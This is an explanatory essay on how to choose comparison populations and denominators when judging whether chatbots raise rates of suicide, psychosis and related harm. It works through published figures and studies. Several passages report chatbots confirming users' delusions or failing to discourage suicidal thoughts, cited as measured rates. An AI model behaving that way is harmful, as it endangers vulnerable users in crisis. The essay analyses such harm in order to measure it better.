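# Choosing comparison populations when judging whether a deployed AI raises harm rates

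## Why a count of harmed users needs a comparison

When some users of an AI system come to harm, the system may have contributed, or the same people might have come to harm anyway. If a product has enough users, some of them will die, fall ill or crash their cars in any given week. To find out whether the product makes such events more frequent, investigators estimate how often they would have happened to the same users without it. For that estimate, they use the harm rate in a group of people called the comparison population. Epidemiologists have studied drugs, vaccines and workplace chemicals this way for decades, while chatbots and automated cars are newer subjects.

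In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a much-repeated example of a count without a comparison. He told Tucker Carlson in an interview that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). "Assuming this is right", 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still die by suicide. His starting figure is close to the World Health Organization's estimate. *Suicide worldwide in 2021* puts the year's deaths at 727,000, or about 14,000 a week, which would lower his 1,500 to 1,400.

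Altman took a tenth of all suicides because a tenth of all people use ChatGPT, but that works only if users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. Multiplying the world's suicides and its population by the same share always gives users the world's suicide rate, whatever that share is. If users died by suicide at twice the rate of non-users, they would account for about 2,730 of the 15,000 weekly suicides. If they died at half the rate, they would account for about 790. Altman's method gives 1,500 in both cases, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT raises the suicide rate, lowers it or has no effect.

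The general population's suicide rate gives only a rough idea of how many suicides to expect among users if the product has no effect, because suicide rates depend on who the users are and where they live. UN News (2025) reports 8.9 suicides per 100,000 people worldwide in 2021 and 11.5 in Africa. A proper expected number would account for users' country, age and sex.

The figure's meaning also changed as people repeated it. Roytburg (2025), in *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched*, described the 1,500 as people with suicidal thoughts who may have spoken to the system, and Altman himself guessed that "they probably talked about it". But the calculation doesn't use any data on what people typed. It is separate from OpenAI's weekly percentages of users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning.

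Four months later, people were still arguing from bare counts. Elon Musk amplified a post alleging that ChatGPT had caused nine deaths, five of them suicides, since its release in 2022. Altman answered within hours, "Almost a billion people use it", according to NDTV; Complex dates his reply to 20 January. The nine are deaths that somebody had publicly blamed on the chatbot. They cannot be all the users who died, because on Altman's own arithmetic some 1,500 users would die by suicide in an ordinary week. A billion users is therefore the wrong denominator (the number a count of cases is divided by), and dividing nine by a billion does not show that the danger is negligible.

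The number of harmed users also rises as more people use the product. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Even if each user's risk of death had stayed the same, deaths among users would have risen about sixfold over that period.

### Risks, rates and person-time

A *risk* is the share of a group that comes to harm within a stated period. An epidemiology textbook from the CDC, the US public health agency, describes 189 men with diabetes, 100 of whom died during 13 years of follow-up. Their risk of death over those 13 years was 53%, and the percentage can't be interpreted without the period.

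Risk is a suitable measure for groups in which everyone starts together and stays to the end. Chatbot users sign up, lapse and come back, so it makes more sense to count *person-time*, the total time that all the people in a group spend under observation. Twelve thousand people who each use a chatbot for one month contribute 1,000 person-years, as do 500 people who each use it for two years.

A *rate* is the number of new cases divided by person-time. In the CDC example, 72 women with diabetes died during 1,862 person-years of observation, a rate of 38.6 deaths per 1,000 person-years. According to the textbook, person-time treats ten people followed for one year as equal to one person followed for ten, which is sound only if the risk stays constant. If a chatbot caused harm mainly after months of heavy use, the 12,000 short-term users and the 500 long-term users could have identical person-years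 but very different numbers of cases.

Two rates can be compared by division or subtraction. Among the women without diabetes in the same study, 511 died in 36,653 person-years, or 13.9 per 1,000. The *rate ratio* is 38.6 divided by 13.9, or about 2.8. The *rate difference* is 38.6 minus 13.9, or 24.7 additional deaths per 1,000 person-years. Ricchetti-Masterson, Lopes and Yeatts (2013), in *Summary of Epidemiologic Measures of Association*, list the two as separate measures and advise against calling the ratio a "relative risk", a common but imprecise label.

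When a harm is rare and a product is very widely used, the ratio and the difference can give quite different impressions. Altman's figure of 1,500 deaths a week comes to 78,000 a year. Relative to that baseline, a rate ratio of 1.01 looks negligible, and few studies could distinguish it from 1, but it would mean about 780 additional deaths a year.

### Counterfactuals, confounding and self-selection

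Neither measure shows the system's effect unless the second rate is the *counterfactual* one, meaning the rate of harm the same people would have had if they had not used the system, or had used something else. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, explain the idea with two imaginary heart patients. Zeus receives a transplant and dies within five days, but he would have lived without it, so the transplant caused his death. Hera receives one and survives, but she would have survived anyway, so the transplant made no difference to her survival. In real life nobody sees both outcomes for one person, so effects on individuals generally can't be determined. Average effects over a group are easier to estimate, because a second group's outcomes can sometimes be used to estimate what would have happened to the first.

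How well it does so is a matter of arithmetic. Let *R*₁ be the harm rate among users, *R*₀ the rate the same users would have had without the AI, and *C* the rate in the comparison population. Then

*R*₁ − *C* = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) + (*R*₀ − *C*)

The observed difference in harm rates between an AI's users and a comparison population is the sum of the AI's effect on its users and the difference that would have existed between the two groups anyway. Suppose users have 20 cases per 100,000 person-years and the comparison population has 10. If the users would have had 17 without the AI, then the AI caused 3 of the 10 additional cases, and the other 7 reflect the existing difference between the groups. The observed rate ratio is 2.0, but the ratio attributable to the AI is 20/17, or about 1.2.

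The usual reason for a gap in the second bracket is *confounding*, which is distortion that arises when something other than the AI affects the harm and differs between users and the comparison group. Depression is a likely example. In a hypothetical population, 4,000 of 10,000 users have depression, compared with 1,000 of 10,000 non-users. Each year, 1% of people with depression and 0.1% of everyone else come to some harm, and the chatbot has no effect on either rate. There would be 40 + 6 = 46 cases among users and 10 + 9 = 19 among non-users. A study that ignored depression would report that users came to harm 2.4 times as often, even though the chatbot caused none of the difference.

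Groups come to differ like this because of *self-selection*: people decide for themselves whether to use a system, confide in it or report harm. Reporting alone can greatly distort a harm rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 users are harmed and 8 of them answer a survey, but only 72 of the other 990 users do. Then 10% of respondents were harmed, compared with 1% of all users. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examined 185 accounts from self-selected people who believed a chatbot had damaged someone's mental health. The paper states that it was not intended to estimate how common such harm is or to determine whether chatbots caused it. Such a collection can describe the kinds of harm that a later study should count.

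Choice may also affect how people respond to the product, not just which people use it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a 28-day trial in which participants were asked to talk to a chatbot for at least five minutes a day. At the start, they said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both for talking about personal issues. The main finding was that AI emotional support is better only when people choose it, so an average over everyone may describe neither those who seek such support nor those who would rather not have it.

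### Blaming wrongly and clearing wrongly

A bad comparison can mislead in either direction. The International Agency for Research on Cancer notes in its handbook on bias that confounding can produce an association where no effect exists or hide a real effect.

The more familiar mistake is to blame the product for cases that would have occurred anyway. This mistake is hard to rule out in the debate over "AI psychosis", in which people develop or deepen delusions while talking to chatbots. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* surveyed 4,156 readers about people close to them and sorted 60 of the cases they described. Nineteen of the people had a psychotic illness before they used the AI, and another 19 had major risk factors such as drug use. Sixteen had picked up strange ideas without being clearly psychotic. Only six had become psychotic with no earlier warning sign that the respondent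 mentioned.

Those figures do not show that the chatbot caused six of the cases and played no part in most of the others. A person with bipolar disorder might have stayed well for years had a chatbot not encouraged a grandiose idea at a bad moment. Every year, some people have a first psychotic episode without any chatbot involved, so the six may include coincidences. Case histories can make a causal story more or less plausible, but knowing how many cases are *additional* requires the rate of psychosis among comparable people who did not use the AI.

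Even when the cause of a harm is well established, it can be unclear which individual cases it produced. The CDC textbook cites lung cancer deaths at 0.57 per 1,000 people a year among light smokers and 0.07 among nonsmokers. If the groups are otherwise alike, smoking accounts for about 88% of the light smokers' lung cancer deaths, and the other 12% would have happened anyway. These rates can't be used to identify which patients died because they smoked.

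The opposite mistake is to clear a product because its users come to harm at an ordinary rate. Suppose a chatbot's users have 9 cases per 100,000 person-years, the same as the national rate. If they are also healthier and better off than the nation as a whole, they might have had only 6 without the chatbot. In that case the product has raised their rate by half, even though the ratio of their rate to the national rate is 1.0. In the earlier equation, the second bracket is now negative and cancels the effect. Whether chatbot users start out at higher or lower risk than other people is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by product, since a companion app may attract lonely people and a coding assistant may attract people with jobs.

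An ordinary rate can also conceal harm, even when the comparison is perfect. Hernán and Robins tabulate both outcomes for 20 members of Zeus's family. Ten would die with a transplant and ten without, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant changes the outcome for 12 of the 20, killing six who would have lived and saving six who would have died. Chatbots may similarly harm some users and help others. In the interview where he gave his estimate, Altman said he hears all day about lives that ChatGPT saved. If he is right, and the claims in the lawsuits against his company are also right, a rate ratio near 1 would accurately describe the overall rate but would not be a defence in any particular case.

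### Compared with what

"Without the AI" can mean several alternatives, though so far it has stood for only one. Hernán and Robins remark that "the causal effect of aspirin" has no meaning until one specifies the dose, the duration and the alternative course of action. The same is true of the effect of a chatbot. Suppose a group of users has 10 cases of some harm per 100,000 person-years with the current version of a chatbot. The invented rates below are those the same people would have had under five alternatives.

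| Alternative | Rate under the alternative | Rate ratio for the chatbot | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.5 | 0.8 | Are users worse off than if they had gone without AI? |
| A search engine | 10 | 1.0 | Does conversation add danger to looking things up? |
| A friend or therapist | 5 | 2.0 | Is the chatbot a poor substitute for human help? |
| Another chatbot | 8 | 1.25 | Is this product more dangerous than a rival? |
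| An earlier version of the same model | 20 | 0.5 | Did the latest release make matters worse? |

All five ratios are correct, and a company and its critics could each quote one honestly. Altman was comparing AI with a search engine when he told Carlson that people could also find certain dangerous information on Google. Parents who say their child would otherwise have come to them are comparing it with talking to a person.

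Researchers who model the risks of AI often start from the first row. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates a "baseline risk" without large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and then the "marginal risk" that they add. This comparison helps show whether the technology as a whole does damage. It is less useful to a developer deciding whether to ship an update, because users who don't get the new version will mostly get the old one. "The chatbot" can also refer to several different versions. Hernán and Robins point out that a transplant by one surgeon may kill a patient whom another surgeon would have saved, so one has to name the version of the treatment as well as the alternative.

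The definition of harm also matters when there are three or more options. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) examine a formal definition under which an option is harmful to the extent that it leaves people worse off than another option would have. Using three tuberculosis treatments, they show that pairwise comparisons can be circular, with B less harmful than A, C less harmful than B, but C more harmful than A.

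An invented case with three people shows how that can happen if one only counts who ends up worse off. The first person does best with C, then B, then A. The second does best with A, then C, then B, and the third with B, then A, then C. Moving from A to B leaves only the second person worse off, and moving from B to C leaves only the third worse off. But moving from A to C leaves two of the three worse off. Sawant and Stensrud avoid this by ranking options on their expected results, without considering what would have happened to each individual. Harm rates can be ranked the same way, because one population's rates under the different options fall into a single order.

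### Where the comparison can come from

Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same users without the AI, so investigators need a substitute. The general population is the easiest to obtain, since national statistics for people of the same age, sex and country indicate how many cases the users would have had at ordinary rates. Similar people who do not use the AI are a closer match. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared users of companion chatbots with three such groups: people who used other language models, people who used voice assistants and people who used no AI. Investigators can also compare the same people at different times, such as before and after they started using a chatbot, which removes fixed differences between people.

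Researchers can also assign access at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, although the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with other people on days 7 and 14. Researchers still have to choose the alternative activity in a randomized study, and this result applies to chatbots compared with word games. A comparison with three weeks of phone calls to a friend might have given a different result.

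## Stating the question and choosing the denominator

An investigator has to write down a specific question before choosing a comparison population. "Does ChatGPT make people suicidal?" has no numerical answer, because it doesn't specify which people, which event or which period. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha and colleagues propose a template called SORT: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" *S* is the subject, whoever or whatever is at risk. *O* is the opportunity, which exposes the subject to the harm. *R* is the risk event to count, and *T* is the timeframe.

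The same worry about chatbots and psychosis can lead to quite different questions, and a good answer to one leaves the other open. One question is how many adults in Denmark who talk to a chatbot every week have a first psychotic episode each year. Answering it requires medical records to count the people who became ill. Another is how many of each month's conversations in which a user voices a delusion include a reply agreeing with it. Those replies can be counted from chat logs.

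Some questions are too narrow to answer. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of searching for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance. A search of news reports would find few cases that meet every criterion and many that miss one, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived an attempt. Mengesha and colleagues suggest rewriting the question when near misses heavily outnumber full matches.

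SORT is based on PICO (patient, intervention, comparison, outcome), a template doctors use to frame questions about treatments. SORT has no equivalent of the "comparison", which suits its purpose of tracking a harm from one year to the next. Finding out whether a system *raises* the harm rate requires a fifth element, "compared with whom". But the other four need to be specified first, and published figures on chatbots define them so differently that the figures can rarely be compared with each other.

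### Separating more use from more harm per use

Growth in use alone can raise a count of harmful events, so Mengesha and colleagues estimate both total harm, *H*, and total exposure, *E*, for each period. They define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. Harm per exposure is *H*/*E*, so if harm doubles while exposure quadruples, harm per exposure halves.

The trends in exposure and in harm per exposure together give four labels. "Escalating" means both are rising, and "Receding" means both are falling. "Mitigating" means exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls, and "Concentrating" means exposure is falling while harm per exposure rises. If the data are too poor to tell, the label is "Unclassifiable", which is treated as a finding in its own right.

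Their main worked case concerns chatbots and self-harm in the US. The subjects are conversations, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support regarding suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. Nobody publishes a count of such conversations, so the authors built one from partial sources:

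1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users month by month, scaled them up to cover rival chatbots using shares of web traffic, and assumed that about 18% were in the US. This gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
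3. They multiplied again by the share of undesired replies, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

Exposure, the number of relevant conversations, rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations with a bad reply rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of relevant conversations fell from 60% to 33%, so the case is labeled "Mitigating". The label was tested by rerunning the classification many times with random errors, using an uncertainty factor of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure. "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%.

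Even those weights may be too high, because they don't allow for the calculation's main weakness. OpenAI measured the 0.15% once, in autumn 2025, but the calculation applies it to every month from January 2024. Estimated exposure therefore changes only with the number of users. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots over those two years, the estimate would not reflect it.

The fall in harm per conversation is inferred entirely from OpenAI's test scores for successive models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company chose test conversations on which models were likely to fail, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high. The direction of change is better supported. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems,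 published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These results are evidence about harm per exposure, but simulated conversations can't show how many real users are in crisis, so they don't change the estimate of exposure.

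The risk event in this case study is also a bad reply, whether or not it hurt anyone. A regulator can use the result to judge whether chatbots give better answers than they used to, but not whether suicide attempts among users rose or fell.

### What each denominator hides

The subject and the opportunity together fix the denominator. For chatbots there are at least seven candidates.

| Denominator | What it hides |
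|---|---|
| Registered users | People who signed up, tried the product once and left |
| Weekly users | How much each person used it, and anyone who has stopped, including people who stopped because they came to harm |
| Conversations | How long each one ran, and how many came from the same person |
| Messages | How many people wrote them |
| Hours of use | What the time went on, and whether the hundredth hour is riskier than the first |
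| People who raise the subject | Everyone who is in trouble but never mentions it |
| Patients | Users who never see a clinician, and patients who never use a chatbot |

Hours are the closest equivalent to the miles that analysts use for cars, but none of the published estimates discussed below uses them.

The most serious distortion comes from heavy use by a few people. Suppose 990 of a chatbot's 1,000 weekly users send 10 messages each and the other 10 send 1,000 each. Those 10 heavy users are 1% of users but write just over half of the messages. If 2 of them come to harm and nobody else does, the harm rate is 0.2% among all users but 20% among heavy users. A product team looking at the overall rate might conclude that little needs fixing.

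Actual use is uneven too. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of US adolescents and young adults, found that 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 5.8% did so daily or almost daily. If a harm affected only these frequent users, its rate would be about 17 times lower when calculated over everyone who had ever asked than when calculated over the frequent users alone.

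Conversations also vary in how much exposure they represent. A request for a recipe and a night-long exchange about government surveillance each count as one conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) points out that real conversations often run to tens or hundreds of rounds. They may also include uploaded documents and long stories written by the chatbot.

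The largest published set of per-conversation rates comes from Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. The severe grade, which covers replies that confirm a delusion or supply fabricated information, applied to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

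The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that did damage, because the researchers searched for these signs in moderate cases as well as severe ones. They consider 0.048% a likely lower bound, since people who act on bad advice and regret it may never return to tell the chatbot.

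These percentages can't be converted into numbers of people because the researchers, for privacy reasons, analysed single transcripts without linking those from the same user. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Those conversations could come from 76,000 people or from far fewer people who each had many of them.

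Tangermann's article for the technology site Futurism, *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*, reported that one in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion". This wording presents a possible effect as an actual one, though the article later explains that the research focused on potential rather than confirmed harm. The headline also presents a share of conversations as the frequency of an illness.

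A rate per conversation also depends on what else people use the product for. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. Suppose 100 conversations about relationships include 8 worrying ones, and 900 on other subjects include 9. The overall rate is 1.7%. If programmers then add 1,000 conversations, 5 of them worrying, the overall rate drops to 1.1%, although the rate for conversations about relationships is still 8%. A company could therefore report a falling rate of harm by selling more coding subscriptions, without changing its chatbot.

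Messages dilute a harm further. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The gap between the two tells us less than it might seem to. Suppose the affected users write *k* times as many messages as the average user, and a fraction *f* of what they write shows the signs. Then

0.07% × *k* × *f* = 0.01%

so *k* × *f* is one seventh. If these users write an average amount, about one in seven of their messages shows signs of illness. If they write ten times the average, it is one in 70. OpenAI's two percentages are consistent with either, and they describe quite different people.

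The equation can't convert between the two suicide figures because they differ in definition as well as denominator. The 0.15% figure is the share of weekly users who had conversations with *explicit* indicators of potential suicidal *planning* or intent. The 0.05% figure is the share of messages that contain *explicit or implicit* indicators of suicidal *ideation* or intent, which is a looser standard.

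Restricting the denominator to people who raise the subject gets closer to those at risk, but its size then depends on what counts as raising it. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* applied two definitions to the same 620,699 conversations. Under the strict definition, which required the user to ask explicitly for help, 0.21% concerned mental health, while 4.90% did under the broad one, 23 times as many. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) gave each conversation a single topic from a list of 40 and labelled 6,639 (about 3.6%) as mental health.

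Surveys of people produce much larger percentages. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, collected published claims that ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users and settled on about 27%. They attribute the spread to mixed data sources and the lack of standard definitions. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists a survey from early 2024 in which 5% of US students had sought such support, and another in which 49% of US adults with a current or past mental health condition had. The 27% and 4.90% figures differ partly because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of conversations. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a panic attack once and about spreadsheets for the rest of the year is included in the 27%, but nearly all of that person's conversations fall outside the 4.90%.

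Suppose 100 cases of some harm occur among a million users. The rate is 1 in 10,000 users. If 27% of them use the chatbot for mental health, and all the cases come from that group, the rate within it is 1 in 2,700. With 3% it would be 1 in 300, and with 70% it would be 1 in 7,000. The harm rate therefore varies 23-fold across the published claims about this denominator, even with the same number of cases.

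### Weekly shares and yearly shares

Commentators often compare OpenAI's 0.15% with surveys of suicidal behaviour, but the surveys cover a year and OpenAI's figure covers a week. Both measure *prevalence*, the share of people with a condition during a given window, rather than *incidence*, the rate of new cases. Prevalence grows with the length of the window and of each episode, so a weekly figure should be lower than a yearly one even if the populations are identical.

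According to SAMHSA (2026), the US agency that runs the country's main survey of drug use and mental health, 1.8% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2025. To see what share one would expect in a week, assume that each of these people has one episode a year, that the episodes are spread evenly over the calendar and that each lasts *L* weeks. Let *d* be the fraction of those in an episode who reveal it to a chatbot that week. Then the expected weekly share is

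1.8% × (*L*/52) × *d*

Neither *L* nor *d* is known for chatbot users. Some plausible values give the following results.

| Length of episode | Share who reveal it | Expected weekly share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | All | 0.14% |
| 12 weeks | One third | 0.14% |
| 4 weeks | One third | 0.05% |
| 12 weeks | All | 0.42% |

The top two rows nearly match OpenAI's figure of 0.15% under quite different assumptions. One is based on short suicidal crises that everybody tells the chatbot about, and the other on crises that last three times as long and that most people keep to themselves. If the third row were right, ChatGPT's users would show signs of suicidal planning about three times as often as the survey predicts, compared with about a third as often if the fourth were right. An argument that ChatGPT's users are unusually suicidal, or unusually safe, therefore needs evidence that the 0.15% doesn't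 provide, about how long crises last and how many people disclose them.

The expected figure also depends on who the users are. Among Americans aged 12 to 17, SAMHSA found that 5.1% made a plan in 2025, nearly three times the adult share. If episodes lasted four weeks and were always disclosed, the expected weekly figure for that age group would be 0.39%. OpenAI's figure covers users of all ages and countries, whereas the survey covers only the US.

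The weekly figure implies a yearly share of 0.15% if the same people showed the signs every week, and 52 times that, or 7.8%, if different people showed them each week. The higher figure exceeds the 5.3% of American adults who told SAMHSA that they had seriously thought about suicide during the year, so if users resemble American adults, many of those who show the signs must do so in more than one week.

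The same reasoning applies to the 12 million US conversations that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025. They added up weekly users, so the number counts weeks in which a user showed the signs. Someone in difficulty for ten weeks appears ten times. SAMHSA's figures imply that about 6.2 million Americans aged 12 or over made a suicide plan in all of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of 243 million weekly users has a similar flaw. It would amount to more than four in five Americans aged 12 or over, most likely because people who use two chatbots are counted twice.

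The 0.15% is still useful for planning. *Who's in Charge?* cites more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The quality of a reply may matter a lot to these people, and there are enough of them to justify spending money on safeguards. The figure could also show change over time if OpenAI kept its method fixed, although the company warns that future measurements may not be comparable and that small differences in how it detects such rare conversations can change the result considerably. But the figure includes people who were suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, people whom the chatbot made worse and people whom it helped, and it would be the same if all of them had already been in crisis when they came to the chatbot.

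### Patients and acquaintances

Medical records offer a different denominator and include clinicians' diagnoses. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for AI-related words in notes from December 2022 to April 2026, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes. Of 215,712 patients, 73 met the criteria. In 28 cases, the notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. Another 17 patients had used AI for ordinary purposes, such as looking up recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI without any documented chatbot use.

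Twenty-eight of 215,712 patients is 0.013%. The paper says this "converges with" OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, but it is hard to see how. Even ignoring the different denominators, 0.07% is more than five times 0.013%. The 0.01% estimate is closer, but it is a share of messages, not patients.

The time windows differ by a larger factor than the percentages do. If 0.07% of Vanderbilt's patients had shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, that would have been 151 people. The researchers found 28 in 176 weeks. If each case lasted eight weeks and all the patients stayed in care throughout, about 0.0006% of patients would have been affected in an average week, less than a hundredth of OpenAI's figure. Most patients probably weren't in care for the whole period. If they were in care for one year on average, the weekly figure rises to 0.002%, which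 is still 35 times lower than OpenAI's.

OpenAI and the Vanderbilt researchers also counted different events. OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not ChatGPT was involved. Bergson and colleagues counted patients only if their clinicians had recorded that a chatbot was involved and the two raters then judged that it had made matters worse. The Vanderbilt number should therefore be far smaller, as it is. The difference is no reason to doubt either estimate, but the two don't corroborate each other.

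The authors also use the wrong denominator. They describe the 0.013% as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but they divided by everyone who received mental health care, including people treated for anxiety or insomnia. They should have divided by the number of patients with a psychotic disorder, which they don't report. If that were 5% of the total, the share would be 28 in about 10,800, or 0.26%, which is twenty times as high.

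The records do contain information about individuals that chat statistics lack. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 who had used AI in an ordinary way. The authors suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. A first episode is also when a clinician first asks the patient what has changed recently, which may make chatbot use more likely to be recorded in the notes.

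An earlier study in Denmark shows how easily such percentages coincide. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025) searched the records of 53,974 patients in one region's psychiatric services from September 2022 to June 2025. They searched for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", with 20 variant spellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two assessors agreed that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 of them, or 0.07% of all the patients whose records were searched. Aarhus University's *New research* lists delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as the most common problems.

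The 38 Danish cases among 53,974 patients come to 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, but the match is meaningless because the Danish percentage covers almost three years and several kinds of illness. Only 11 of the 38 cases mainly involved delusions. Those 11 are 0.02% of patients, somewhat above Vanderbilt's 0.013% over a shorter period, but the Danish researchers did not require a diagnosis of psychosis, and the two teams searched for different words.

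The same 38 patients look far more alarming as 30% of the 126 patients whose notes mention a chatbot. But clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, and they had more reason to write about one that seemed to be causing trouble than about one used for everyday tasks. The true share of harmed patients among those who used chatbots is probably well below 30% and above 0.07%, but these records don't contain enough information to narrow that range. Olsen and colleagues warn against treating their results as an incidence rate, and note that nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example as company when lonely. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the study as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health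 Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), so an incident count would rise by one for all 38 patients.

People who never see a psychiatrist are missing from both sets of records. The Astral Codex Ten reader survey could include some of them because it asked about acquaintances. Psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who ran it, invited readers without telling them the subject, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to answer. He asked about AI psychosis in anyone "close" to them, which meant themselves, family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends.

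To get a denominator, Alexander assumed that each respondent had an average of 50 family members and co-workers, which with 100 friends makes 150 people. His 4,156 respondents would then know 623,400 people in total. They reported 77 cases, or about one in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000. His strict estimate of one in 100,000 a year counts only cases with clear psychosis and no earlier warning sign, which were a tenth of the total.

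The weak point is the assumption that each respondent considered 150 people. Few people could list their 100 closest friends, so respondents may have thought of far fewer. If they typically thought of only 50 people, the true denominator would be a third of the one Alexander used. Alexander tested for this by asking the same readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael. If readers were thinking of far fewer than 150 people, both rates would have come out much too low. The survey gave 0.3% for twins, against a known rate of 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, against 1.3% in the US. That is good agreement for an estimate that claims only to be right to within a factor of ten.

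Asking about friends named Michael tests the denominator better than it tests the count. People know whether a friend is called Michael, but they may well not know that a friend has spent three weeks persuading himself, with a chatbot's help, that he has overturned physics. Alexander accepts that his method finds only cases serious enough for friends to notice. Respondents could also overcount, because identifying "signs of AI psychosis" takes judgement in a way that knowing a name does not, and someone who has seen the phrase in the news may apply it to a cousin who merely has eccentric beliefs. The survey included no comparison trait that was both hidden and open to interpretation. A question about another psychiatric condition with a known rate, such as a first manic episode in the past year, would have been a harder test.

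His denominator also includes people who don't use chatbots. If only half of the acquaintances used them, and all the cases came from that half, the loose estimate would rise from one in 8,000 to one in 4,000 users. The Vanderbilt figure similarly depends on how long each patient spent in care. It is one in 26,000 a year if everyone was in care throughout, and one in 7,700 if the average was a year. In the second case, psychiatric patients would have almost the same rate of AI psychosis as the friends of blog readers, when their rate ought to be much higher. Either the clinicians' notes miss most of the cases or the readers were counting something milder, and quite possibly both.

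## Counting the cases: who discloses, who reports and what is detected

A case of AI psychosis gets into medical records only if the patient sees a clinician and mentions the chatbot, and the clinician thinks it worth writing down. Other counts depend on a company's software flagging a conversation, or on a relative, journalist, lawyer or researcher taking an interest. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, and the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope.

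Cases are lost at each step between harm and record, and these losses multiply. Suppose 1,000 users come to harm and 300 of them see a clinician. If one in six of those patients mentions the chatbot and clinicians record half of those mentions, the records will contain 25 cases. News coverage might then prompt clinicians to ask about chatbots, so that one patient in three mentions one and clinicians record every mention. The records would then contain 100 cases, four times as many, even though the number of people harmed has not changed.

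### Confiding in a chatbot

Many people who confide in a chatbot keep it to themselves. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody about it, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. Fewer than 200 chatbot users answered these questions, so the figures could be off by several percentage points.

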